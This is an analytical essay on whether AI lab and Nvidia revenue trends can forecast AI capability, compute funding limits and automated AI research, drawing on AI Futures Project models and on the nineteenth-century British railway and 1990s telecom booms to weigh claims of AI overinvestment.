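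The expected slowdown may reflect limited supply rather than weaker demand. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in August that demand was growing much faster than 70% and that supply set the limit. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026) reports that Nvidia was still saying in December that demand exceeded supply. Nvidia has an interest in saying this, but if it is right, its revenue currently measures how many chips its suppliers can make. That makes its revenue useful for forecasting compute but a poor guide to how much AI work customers want to buy, which is what Erdil's threshold is about.

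Nvidia's revenue and the labs' revenue can diverge for other reasons. The major frontier labs will account for only about 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2026, according to an estimate in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Projects 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth* (2026). Their influence on Nvidia's revenue may be larger, since they rent much of their capacity from companies that buy the chips. Nvidia also supports some of its own sales by guaranteeing other companies' obligations. Gerut reports that these guarantees had reached up to $108.5 billion, mostly for a campus in Ohio that will lease Nvidia compute to OpenAI.

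Even public filings now offer less of an advantage. In December 2026 Nvidia missed the deadline for its quarterly report after finding "material weaknesses" in its internal controls, and said that its auditor's earlier opinion on those controls no longer held, according to Dina (2026), *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*. Weak controls make the reported revenue less certain, though not necessarily wrong.

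### The labs' acceleration

Lab revenue has departed much further from Erdil's rule than Nvidia's has. It rose about fiftyfold between the start of 2024 and August 2026, a little over two and a half years. If growth had started at 3× a year and slowed by 30% with each doubling, that rise would have taken nine and a half years. Growth was also faster in 2026 than in 2025.

Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter of 2026, which a defender of the rule could cite as a sign that the slowdown has started late. This is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, because the previous quarter was exceptional and even the third quarter's pace would more than quadruple revenue in a year.

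The acceleration also reveals a problem with reapplying the rule. Each new forecast starts from the latest growth rate and assumes that growth begins to slow immediately. The formula gave about 2053 when applied to Nvidia's revenue in early 2025, but gives 2042 when applied to its revenue in late 2026, with growth of 1.85× a year. If growth stays high for several more years, the forecast date will keep getting earlier.

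One more year of lab revenue will be a weak test of Erdil's rule. If revenue keeps tripling every year from August 2026, it will reach $315 billion a year in August 2027, compared with about $290 billion under Erdil's rule. Discounts or accounting differences could hide a gap that small. By August 2028 the figures are $945 billion and about $560 billion, which should be easy to tell apart.

### Whether the funding limit still holds

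The acceleration in the labs' revenue weakens the case for Nesov's date more than the case for his mechanism. When he wrote, a $770 billion training system in 2030 looked out of reach because no AI company earned nearly enough to justify it. Even if the two labs' combined revenue now follows Erdil's path, in which growth slows, it will reach about $1.3 trillion a year in August 2030, and the system would cost about seven months of that revenue. The labs would have other expenses, but investors and lenders could cover part of the cost, and the same chips could later be used to serve customers.

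On that path, the limit arrives a year or two later than Nesov expected. If the cost of the largest system kept growing 2.35× a year, it would reach about $1.8 trillion in 2031, roughly equal to the labs' combined annual revenue. In 2032 it would reach $4.3 trillion, far above their revenue. With a sharper slowdown, his original date still looks reasonable. If lab revenue grew only 50% a year from August 2026, it would be about $530 billion in 2030, and a $770 billion system would cost almost a year and a half of revenue.

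Nesov has since described an earlier slowdown in the growth of model size. In a post on *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, he wrote that the year to September 2026 was probably the fastest there will ever be for growth in language models' total parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. He estimated that models with 2 trillion parameters were possible in 2025 and 20 trillion in 2026, and expected 200 trillion in 2028 and 2,000 trillion in 2032. Each tenfold increase takes twice as long as the last, so growth in model size would slow even while spending on training systems kept rising.

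## The view that revenue adds little to direct measures of capability

Erdil disagrees with You and Bye about how long fast growth will last, but all three start from revenue. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, prefers to start from what AI systems can do. In an online discussion of the group's forecasting model, a reader argued that revenue is harder to game than a benchmark and has a clearer end point, and asked why the model's makers trusted it more than a revenue trend. Lifland answered that extrapolating revenue is useful but provides much less evidence than the model.

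### Lifland's objections and Kokotajlo's reply

Lifland first asked whose revenue to extrapolate, because OpenAI's and Nvidia's give different dates. Figures from 2026 support this objection. Anthropic's revenue would reach $100 trillion in 2029 if it kept growing 10× a year. OpenAI's would get there in late 2033 at 3× a year, and Nvidia's in 2034 at 2×.

He also called it "a really bad assumption" that revenue will follow a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Startups' growth usually slows a lot as they get larger, so a slowdown should be the default. But forecasters can't estimate the size of the slowdown from past startups, because none grew to the size of the world economy. Base rates alone would therefore imply that artificial general intelligence will never arrive. A forecaster has to think about what AI will be able to do to predict when revenue growth will slow, and could forecast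 those capabilities directly.

Lifland also did not accept that revenue has the clearer end point. He thought time horizons were about as good in this respect, or slightly better, though both were hugely uncertain.

His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo mostly agreed, but saw no huge difference between extrapolating revenue and extrapolating METR's time horizons without the rest of the model. Ideally he would use a weighted mix of the two, and he said his overall forecasts roughly did so.

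Another participant made better use of base rates. Fast-growing companies normally slow down, and most don't keep making dramatically better products after their first success. Long-lasting growth therefore suggests that AI development keeps producing new things worth paying for. The participant suggested watching for growth above 2× a year at revenues of around $100 billion. The two labs' combined revenue has since passed that level while growing more than 3× a year. This is good evidence that AI is an unusual product, but it doesn't show when AI will be able to do any particular job.

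### Time horizons and research automation

The AI Futures Model starts with METR's time horizons. The forecasters guess what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, then extrapolate the trend to estimate how much effective compute such a model would take. They then simulate the leading lab's research to estimate when the lab will reach that amount.

In the simulation, human programmers and AI agents write the code for experiments. Algorithms improve at a rate that depends on this labor, the compute available for experiments, and "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Better algorithms and more training compute raise effective compute, which makes the next AI agents more capable. These agents do more of the coding, which speeds up research again. Once AI does all the coding, it gradually takes over research taste too. The loop leads to a Superhuman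 AI Researcher, an AI that makes human researchers obsolete. The forecasters run the simulation many times with different parameters to get a range of dates.

Customers play no part in this loop. The forecasters supply compute growth as an input, and better software accounts for most of the progress in most simulations. A lab's own AI agents could therefore make its models much more capable before any customer paid for the improvement.

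The time horizon method has a serious weakness. If AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, time horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Forecasters disagree about how strongly this already applies, so they predict very different dates.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a simplified timelines model with conservative assumptions. If compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates, the model's median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. In most simulations, research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035.

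Revenue still matters to such a forecast because labs need money to pay for compute. If Anthropic's compute spending of about $40 billion a year only doubled each year, it would reach $2.6 trillion in 2032. A forecast for 2027 depends much less on future revenue, since labs order data centers a year or two ahead. Lifland's case against using revenue is therefore stronger for short timelines than for long ones.

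### Measuring the speedup of programmers

In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to estimate the effective compute an Automated Coder would need. One uses revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading labs. An uplift of 1× means no speedup, so they extrapolate uplift minus one:

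months to Automated Coder = D × log₂((U_AC − 1) ÷ (U_now − 1))

D is the number of months it takes uplift minus one to double, U_now is today's uplift, and U_AC is the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives. Kokotajlo's median estimates were 5 months, 2× and 20×. With these values, uplift minus one has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. The table shows the effect of changing one of his estimates.

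| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Current uplift is 4× | September 2027 |
| Current uplift is 1.2× | May 2029 |
| Current uplift is 1.04× | April 2030 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder requires 32× | September 2028 |

Raising the required uplift from 20× to 32× delays the date by less than four months. This low sensitivity is the method's main attraction, because forecasters are much less sure what revenue or time horizon an Automated Coder implies.

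Today's uplift is harder to measure. A METR study found 1.04× to 1.2×, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic staff reported an average of 4×, though employees may well overestimate how much AI helps them. The choice between these figures moves the date by up to two and a half years. Revenue is known far more precisely, even with the labs' different accounting methods.

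A reader of the post raised the more basic objection that AI might make programmers many times faster but still be useless without them, in which case no speedup would justify firing them. The full model partly addresses this by simulating the share of coding tasks that AI can do, and the required uplift is 32× in its median case. But the shape of that automation curve is an assumption.

### From revenue to an Automated Coder

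You and Bye point their readers to the AI Futures Project's revenue method as a model that links AI revenue to the automation of coding and research. It relates revenue to capability instead of time, in keeping with Lifland's argument that predicting revenue requires thinking about capability. As a formula, the tenfold rise in revenue that the forecasters found for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is:

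R = R₀ × 10^((E − E₀) ÷ 15)

R is the leading lab's expected annualized revenue at an ECI score of E, and R₀ and E₀ are today's revenue and score. The AI Futures Project put the current score at 161, rising 15 points a year, so the fit by itself implies that revenue will grow 10× a year. At the forecasters' lower estimate of 5–7× a year, revenue would now take about 18 to 21 points to grow tenfold.

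Some evidence supports the lower rate. You and Bye put OpenAI's revenue at $13 billion a year in August 2025, when it was the larger lab, and Anthropic's at $65 billion a year by the end of July 2026. The leading lab's revenue therefore grew about fivefold, even though Anthropic's revenue grew much faster as it overtook OpenAI.

Suppose the forecasters guess that the leading lab will earn $1 trillion a year when it first has an Automated Coder. Starting from $65 billion and growing 6× a year, revenue would reach that level in early 2028, when the ECI score would be about 184. The date would be mid-2027 if the right figure were $300 billion, and September 2028 if it were $3 trillion.

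The model uses this score to set the effective compute required, then simulates the lab's research to determine when the lab reaches that level. The forecast can therefore reflect changes that a plain revenue trend would miss. If a shortage of data centers halved ECI growth to 7.5 points a year, the $1 trillion date would move from early 2028 to August 2029. Research automation could instead bring the date forward.

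The forecasters acknowledged that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a lab uses to serve customers. Revenue might not stay exponential in ECI even if neither changed. They gave the most weight to uplift, and noted that time horizons measure coding ability more directly than revenue does.

### What the methods added to the forecasts

The three methods agreed so closely that revenue had little effect on the group's conclusions. The table shows each forecaster's median date for the Automated Coder, adjusted for factors outside the model.

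| Forecast published | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The August forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of one arriving only after October 2070. He put his median later than the model's to allow for undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of training data.

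Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model, but their forecasts remained more than two years apart. When a reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* pointed out that their forecasts for a more advanced AI weren't converging either, Lifland called the situation "somewhat concerning". Direct measures of capability have moved both forecasters toward earlier dates but haven't settled their disagreement.

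The group also compares events with *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that quantitative measures were moving at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. By August the estimate was 70–90%. The scenario placed the Automated Coder around the start of 2027. At 75% of the predicted pace, it would arrive in mid-2027.

Revenue and capability measures can diverge widely. In the first round of grading, lab revenue was at 80% of its predicted level, while coding uplift was at only 17%. Revenue has since passed its predicted level. The forecasters say uplift fell short partly because they had overestimated how much AI was helping programmers when the scenario began.

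### Models used inside the lab

A lab can use its strongest model for months before selling it. Anthropic deployed Claude Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, six weeks before its April 7 release. This delay barely affects the revenue signal. At 15 points a year, ECI rises by less than two points in six weeks, which corresponds to about 30% more revenue on the fitted curve. If a lab withheld its best model for a year, the same calculation implies that its revenue would be too low by a factor of ten.

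Internal use can also reduce revenue directly. Suppose a lab uses 60% of its compute to serve customers and then moves a third of that to its own research agents. If it was already running at full capacity and prices stay the same, its revenue falls by a third while its research speeds up. An outsider who used revenue to measure capability would wrongly conclude that the lab had become less capable.

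Money limits how long a lab can do this. Anthropic's purchase commitments for the next twelve months roughly equal a year of its revenue, so it can't turn away many customers unless investors make up the difference. But even a short delay could matter if AI research accelerates sharply.

In autumn 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. METR said anything from 1.3× to 3× would not surprise it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by 1.7×. All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029.

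None of the methods in this update used revenue. They included extrapolations of research taste, staff reports about uplift, and the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs. The simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. When the forecasters kept only the runs of the AI Futures Model that matched the 1.7× estimate, the median date was February 2027.

Meanwhile, Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth had slowed from 144% to 47%. Price cuts explain some of that, but no one could have inferred from revenue alone that research had accelerated. This is the strongest evidence for Lifland's view. It also counts against his model, since even Kokotajlo's version had assigned less than a 4% chance to so large a speedup by November. Looking inside the lab was more informative than extrapolating revenue or capability from outside.

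Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agreed with the direction of the change but thought some people were overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He added that forecasters should have made much of this update months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal progress. Outsiders can seldom check such accounts, but they can follow revenue regularly.

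### Revenue growth without better models

According to You and Bye, revenue would also almost certainly keep growing for a while if models stopped improving immediately, because more people and companies would adopt the existing ones. They expect AI to eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if capability stops improving in August 2027, provided that benchmark scores and revenue both grow quickly until then, taking the two labs' revenue past $300 billion a year.

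That growth would lead the revenue method to overestimate capability. On the fitted curve, a rise from $300 billion to $1 trillion corresponds to about 8 more ECI points, or six months of progress at the recent rate, but the actual gain in this scenario would be zero. Benchmark scores would show the freeze as soon as new models stopped beating old ones, perhaps years before it became visible in revenue.

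## The view that investment has outrun demand, and the record of earlier booms

The labs' revenue can grow several-fold a year and still be too small to pay for all the data centers companies are building for AI. Skeptics who think this is happening mostly accept that AI is useful, but they expect data center owners to find that they have built more capacity than they can rent out at a profit, and then to cut spending. In that case, a forecast of compute based on current investment would be too high, however good the models were.

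### The skeptics' case in late 2026

In *More to the Story than Nvidia*, the economist Stephen Roach (2026) argues from the size of the boom that construction on the planned scale "won't happen". He cites a tabulation of data center projects totaling about $10 trillion through 2032, or 3.6% of GDP over seven years (US GDP, judging from the figures). Five earlier booms, in canals, railroads, electrification, highways and telecoms, averaged 1.1%.

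He also thinks the builders are running short of their own money. The cash flow of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle is turning negative in 2026, which makes them more dependent on debt. Alphabet's net borrowing exceeded $75 billion in the first nine months of the year, up from just over $11 billion in the same months of 2025.

This shift to debt worries central banks. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warns that trouble in one market is now more likely to spread to others. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expects the hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the previous year's amount. The Bank puts their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than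 $4 trillion, and says these could come under strain if expectations of AI revenue fell. *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026), which uses a broader count of AI debt, reports that about $450 billion had been issued in 2026 by the start of October.

That title quotes the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey. In November he said that a delay in profits could be enough to cause trouble, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). Mark Zandi of Moody's sees a "looming math problem", in which revenue can't keep paying for both infrastructure and shareholders' returns. He told Pringle (2026), in *AI investors face a ‘looming math problem,’ warns top economist*, that investors were right about the Internet's economic potential 25 years ago but many still lost a lot of money.

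None of these warnings is a forecast of when spending will fall. The Bank also credits AI investment with supporting global growth and found that recent swings in AI share prices had done little damage to other markets.

### What the equipment has to earn

Most versions of the argument use a method from David Cahn, an investor at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. In 2023 he asked where the industry would find the revenue to justify its chip purchases. His 2024 update, *AI’s $600B Question*, starts with Nvidia's yearly revenue, doubles it because chips are only about half the cost of a data center, and doubles it again because the companies that use the chips need a gross margin of about 50%. The result, $600 billion, is the revenue that one year's chip purchases would have to generate over the chips' working lives. OpenAI, by far the largest seller of AI at the time, had revenue of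 $3.4 billion a year.

Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026 annualizes to $463 billion, which under Cahn's rule requires $1.85 trillion in revenue to justify it. The gap between required and actual revenue has about tripled in dollars since 2024, but it has narrowed as a share of the required amount. OpenAI's 2024 revenue was 0.6% of the amount required then, while the $105 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in August 2026 is 5.7% of the amount required now.

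The formula for a loan with equal yearly payments gives a more precise answer:

annual payment = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

Here r is the return that investors want and n is the life of the equipment in years. If $1 trillion of equipment lasts five years and investors want 10%, the equipment has to earn $264 billion a year. Of this, $200 billion replaces the equipment and the rest is the return. The table shows this amount, in billions of dollars a year, under other assumptions.

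| Life of the equipment | 5% return | 10% return | 15% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 367 | 402 | 438 |
| 5 years | 231 | 264 | 298 |
| 7 years | 173 | 205 | 240 |

The lifespan of the chips matters more than the return. Shortening the lifespan from five years to three adds $138 billion a year, while raising the return from 10% to 15% adds $34 billion.

Power and staff add to the requirement. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of capacity costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. At those rates, $1 trillion buys 26 gigawatts, which cost about $24 billion a year to operate and bring the requirement to about $288 billion.

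The generative AI industry had revenue of very roughly $175 billion a year in June 2026, and data center owners receive only part of that. If the industry spends 60% of its revenue on compute, about the share Anthropic spent in the third quarter, the owners get $105 billion a year. That is a little over a third of what $1 trillion of equipment has to earn.

Some skeptics start from the total spent on AI so far. Collins (2026), in *AI has a $2.5 trillion problem*, puts that total at $1.5 trillion and reports an estimate that earning it back might mean replacing 250 million jobs. That is only $6,000 per job, so the estimate must assume either that the jobs pay very little or that AI companies keep a small part of each salary. The loan formula is easier to check, and it implies that $1.5 trillion of equipment has to earn about $430 billion a year once operating costs are included.

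These comparisons leave out several things, most of which help the industry:

- Buildings and power connections last much longer than chips. If $400 billion of the $1 trillion went to structures with a 20-year life, the payment would fall from $264 billion to about $205 billion a year.
- Many AI chips don't serve generative AI at all. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), outside estimates from mid-2025 had about half of Meta's AI compute running the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Those chips pay for themselves through advertising revenue.
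- Spending in 2026 buys capacity that will open later, when revenue may be much higher.
- An industry total can count the same dollar twice, once when a customer pays an app company and again when that company pays a lab. This makes the gap look smaller than it is.

The third point matters most, because revenue is growing so fast. Suppose companies spend $1 trillion every year and each year's equipment lasts five years. The required revenue then rises for five years, until the oldest chips retire. The table compares this requirement with payments to data center owners, which start at $105 billion and grow at three different rates. Amounts are in billions of dollars a year, and the requirement ignores equipment that companies had already installed.

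| Years of spending | Required | Payments at 2× | Payments at 1.7× | Payments at 1.5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | 210 | 179 | 158 |
| 2 | 575 | 420 | 303 | 236 |
| 3 | 863 | 840 | 516 | 354 |
| 4 | 1,150 | 1,680 | 877 | 532 |
| 5 | 1,438 | 3,360 | 1,491 | 797 |

If payments triple every year, they exceed the requirement within the first year. If they double every year, they exceed it in the fourth year, after a modest shortfall. If they grow 1.5× a year, which would be exceptional in almost any other industry, owners end up about $2.2 trillion short over the five years. The skeptics could therefore be right even if AI revenue keeps growing, as long as its growth slows as quickly as it did at earlier technology companies.

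Forecasts of capex can't show whether demand will keep up with investment, because analysts often derive them from chip sales. Goldman Sachs's baseline forecast is $765 billion of AI capex in 2026, rising to $1.6 trillion a year. Goldman builds this forecast from Wall Street's estimates of Nvidia's future revenue, and states that the approach does not attempt to forecast demand for AI.

### Circular financing

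Some of the revenue that data center owners receive from AI labs is money they invested in those labs. Amazon and Alphabet both own large stakes in Anthropic and both sell it computing power. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends $8 billion of it on renting the company's chips, the cloud company records $8 billion in revenue, which helps it justify building more data centers. If the lab's value then rises, the cloud company also records a profit on its stake. A loss of confidence in the lab would reduce the revenue, the value of the stake and the case for new data centers at the same time.

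*Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Amazon's net income for the second quarter of 2026 included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly from its stake in Anthropic. Alphabet, by contrast, recorded an $8.7 billion loss on equity securities even as its cloud business grew 103%. Revenue at Amazon's cloud business rose 39% in the third quarter, to $46 billion, but Amazon doesn't disclose how much of that came from Anthropic. Outsiders can't tell how much cloud demand would exist without the investments.

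For Anthropic, circular money now explains much less than it did. In 2025 the company expected revenue to cover less than half of its costs, but by the third quarter of 2026 its revenue was well above its compute and infrastructure costs. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 had risen from about 950 to 11,900 in a year. Revenue from customers could therefore have covered the compute Anthropic was using, but not its purchase commitments for later years.

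### British railways in the 1840s

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota, has compared investment with demand in several earlier booms. The largest was Britain's Railway Mania, the subject of his 2010 paper *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*. Private investors supplied nearly all the money. The table uses his figures, with investment and revenue in millions of pounds.

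| Year | Railway investment | Share of GDP | Railway revenue | Revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 4.8 | 1.0% | 4.5 | £2,202 |
| 1845 | 13.1 | 2.4% | 6.1 | £2,499 |
| 1847 | 43.9 | 7.3% | 8.4 | £2,129 |
| 1849 | 24.8 | 4.2% | 11.4 | £1,890 |
| 1852 | 9.7 | 1.7% | 15.0 | £2,045 |
| 1856 | 9.0 | 1.2% | 22.0 | £2,527 |

From 1844 to 1850, Britain spent 4.1% of its GDP on railways. This weakens Roach's claim that spending 3.6% over seven years is too much to be possible, since Britain was much poorer then than the United States is now. Most of the railway shareholders, however, came to regret their investment.

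No one published a forecast of total demand at the time, so Odlyzko worked out what investors must have been assuming. Railway enthusiasts expected a network of at least 20,000 miles within a few years, which would cost £400 million at the promoters' usual estimate of £20,000 a mile. Shareholders hoped for dividends of 10%, or £40 million a year, and even on optimistic assumptions a third of revenue would go to running the trains. Total revenue therefore had to reach £60 million a year by about 1850, ten times its 1845 level and over 10% of GDP, but it was only £15 million in 1852.

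Investors could have foreseen this. Railway companies hired "traffic takers", who counted the stagecoach passengers on a route and assumed that a railway would carry twice as many. The method was crude, but by about 1845 revenue on the lines of the 1830s was within 5–10% of the traffic takers' forecasts.

The same method gives a ceiling on passenger revenue for the whole country. British coach passengers travelled a total of about 358 million miles in 1834. If railways had replaced every coach route, doubled that traffic and charged the usual two pence a mile (a pound was then 240 pence), they would have earned £6 million a year from passengers. Even if freight had brought in as much again, the total would have been only a fifth of what investors needed.

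Almost nobody did this calculation, because the public debate was about whether Britain could raise the money to build the lines. Investors also believed that railway traffic always beat expectations. Passenger numbers did beat expectations, but revenue did not, because many passengers made short trips at low fares. AI companies' usage figures can be misleading in the same way when prices are falling.

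Railway share prices peaked in July 1845 and had fallen 64% by October 1849. Investment in construction peaked two years after share prices, and in 1850 it was still as high as in 1845, because companies would rather finish a line for a small return than abandon it and earn nothing. Parliament authorized about 9,800 miles of new railway between 1844 and 1848. By 1852 the network had grown by about 5,300 miles, or 54% of the authorized mileage. Odlyzko's figure of about 60% also counts the lines already open when the boom began.

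How long demand took to catch up depends on the measure. Revenue per mile fell 27% between 1845 and 1848 and returned to its old level in 1856, eleven years after the boom's peak. Total revenue was £26 million in 1860. It would have reached the expected £60 million in the early 1870s if it kept growing as it had in the 1850s, or in the mid-1880s if it grew steadily from 1860 to its known level in 1905. In 1905 it was £109 million, far more than the enthusiasts of the 1840s had needed, but only 6% of GDP, which had also grown.

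People often cite this history to show that bubbles leave something useful behind. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, asked Odlyzko about this, along with William Quinn and John Turner, who wrote a history of financial bubbles, and they were less optimistic. The losses also didn't stop investors from trying again. Odlyzko describes another railway mania in the 1860s that was about as large in real terms, though smaller relative to the economy.

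### Telecom networks from 1996 to 2001

The telecom boom was much smaller relative to the economy. Odlyzko estimates that new long-distance fiber networks in the United States cost on the order of $100 billion, about 1% of one year's GDP. Telecom companies also spent heavily on mobile and local networks, so total spending in the boom was higher. In *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) date the start of the boom to 1997 and the bust to 2000, and describe the market forecasts of the time as highly inaccurate.

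The best-known claim was that Internet traffic doubled every three months or every 100 days, the latter meaning more than twelvefold growth a year. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001) found in *Growth of the Internet* that traffic was only about doubling each year. In *off-topic*, a post to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko traced the claim to a 1998 US Commerce Department paper that cited the network company UUNET. He thinks UUNET's figures from that time described its network's capacity, not its traffic.

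The claim had once been roughly true. Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* puts US Internet traffic at about 16 terabytes a month at the end of 1994 and 1,500 at the end of 1996, which is a doubling every 3.7 months. The forecasters assumed that this burst would continue, but growth returned to its earlier rate in 1997. Anyone who extrapolates the labs' revenue from a few exceptional quarters risks the same mistake.

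A second mistake was to apply the Internet's growth rate to all long-distance traffic. At the end of 1997 the Internet used only about 10% of long-distance bandwidth. The table shows each kind of traffic projected over the following four years at the growth rates measured at the time.

| Traffic | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Yearly growth | Size at end of 2001, as a share of the 1997 total |
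|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 45% | 10% | 66% |
| Private data lines | 45% | 40% | 173% |
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160% |
| Total | 100% | – | 399% |

The projected total is four times the 1997 level, which matches Odlyzko's estimate of actual demand growth over those years. Capacity grew about 500-fold, because companies laid five times as many miles of fiber and better equipment let each fiber carry about 100 times as much. If Internet traffic had really doubled every 100 days, even this capacity would have been far too small.

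*What investment patterns across equipment and industries tell us* attributes the last surge of communications investment, in 2000, to overly optimistic profit expectations. Coffman and Odlyzko date the crash to when investors realized how far capacity exceeded traffic. According to Noam (2006), the industry had accumulated over $1 trillion in debt worldwide. Its stock market value fell by $4 trillion and its capital investment by half before it stabilized in 2004.

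Telecom companies also engaged in circular dealing, swapping and leasing capacity among themselves. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* separates these deals from physical construction and concludes that the companies' expansion was excessive only when the deals are counted. This finding and the 100-fold gain from better equipment suggest that reckless digging was not the main cause of the glut.

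In *Internet growth myths*, Odlyzko expected the glut to take a long time to clear. If demand had kept growing at the rates in the table, it would have reached 500 times its 1997 level in about 2010, nine years after the boom ended. This is an upper estimate because it counts all the fibers' potential capacity, including capacity that owners had not yet bought the equipment to use.

### Internet revenue before and after 2000

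A revenue forecaster also needs to know what happened to the companies that used the networks. Erdil estimates that Internet companies' worldwide revenue doubled every year on average between 1990 and 2000, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion. He puts it at less than $10 trillion in 2025, at most two further doublings after inflation. Growth thus became about ten times slower once the boom ended.

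His numbers are approximate, since revenue of $10 trillion would mean nearly three real doublings since 2000, while two doublings would imply closer to $6 trillion. On either figure, each doubling took eight years or more.

The slowdown is the best precedent for Erdil's rule that AI revenue will grow more slowly as it rises. But most Internet revenue came after the crash, and revenue of several trillion dollars a year would more than pay for the AI data centers in the calculation above. That growth took 25 years, however, and investors have to recover the cost of the chips in about five.

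### How AI differs

Railways and fiber remained usable even if demand took years to arrive. Railway lines built in the 1840s were still earning money in 1905. By contrast, if the computing power that a dollar buys keeps rising 49% a year, a new chip will offer about seven times as much per dollar as one bought five years earlier. Cahn raised this difference in 2024 in reply to readers who compared chips to railroads. He added that the owner of a rail line between two cities can often set its price, while many companies rent out near-identical computing power.

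Because chips have short lives, overbuilding costs investors more, but the resulting glut ends sooner. If demand took eleven years to catch up, as it did on Britain's railways, two generations of chips would wear out first, though the buildings and power connections would remain. Unlike the fiber glut, a glut of computing power would therefore last some years at most, and the cheap capacity it left behind would soon be out of date.

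Railways, like AI today, already had large revenue during their investment boom, so the revenue that optimists often cite does not set AI apart. In 1847, at the peak of construction, railway revenue was 19% of that year's investment. The generative AI industry's $175 billion in revenue is 23% of Goldman Sachs' $765 billion figure for investment in 2026. But AI revenue is growing much faster. The two labs' combined revenue more than tripled in the first eight months of 2026, while railway revenue rose 17% a year between 1845 and 1847.

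The possible market is also much larger relative to the investment. Railway investors needed about five times the revenue that existing traffic could provide, even on a generous estimate. If AI companies keep spending 60% of their revenue on compute, buying $1 trillion of equipment every year would eventually take about $2.4 trillion in annual revenue. That is 12% of the $20 trillion that Erdil estimates employers pay for work that people can do remotely. This comparison shows only that enough paid work exists, and AI still has to become able to do it at a price that leaves a profit.

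Rental prices are the most direct evidence so far against a glut. Epoch AI reports that the price of an hour on an AI chip rose about 30% in 2026, most likely because of Anthropic and OpenAI. Erdil calculated in 2025 that the industry earned only about $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent, no more than when ChatGPT came out. The rise in rental prices suggests that a unit of compute has since become more valuable to the companies that use it.

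But scarcity can end quickly. Customers struggled to get chips in late 2023, and by mid-2024 Cahn found that most could get them easily. Today's rental prices also can't show what will happen when companies open the capacity they are now building. Cahn himself has become more positive about demand. In *AI in 2026*, he predicted a year of delays in data center construction but faster adoption by users.

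### What the record can predict

Past booms can't show whether AI investment will end in a bust. Britain's earlier railway mania of the 1830s was also huge and wildly speculative, and a skeptic in 1838 could have made most of the arguments that Roach and Zandi make now. Yet Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, found that it was profitable for investors. Share prices collapsed at first, but the lines did well once they opened, and within a few years people thought the collapse had been premature.

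Both railway manias involved enormous spending on a useful technology, but they differed in how much revenue the new lines needed compared with the traffic available. The required-revenue calculation is therefore better evidence than investment's share of GDP, though it is inconclusive for AI while the labs' revenue is still growing 3× a year. If growth fell to 1.5× and companies kept spending $1 trillion a year, the comparison with the 1840s would be much stronger.

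The record of earlier booms is more useful for predicting what a bust would look like. Share prices would probably fall well before construction does, since companies would finish projects they had already started. Railway investment took five years to fall 78% from its peak. AI companies might stop sooner, because they can cancel chip orders more easily than a railway could abandon a half-built line, though their purchase commitments limit this.

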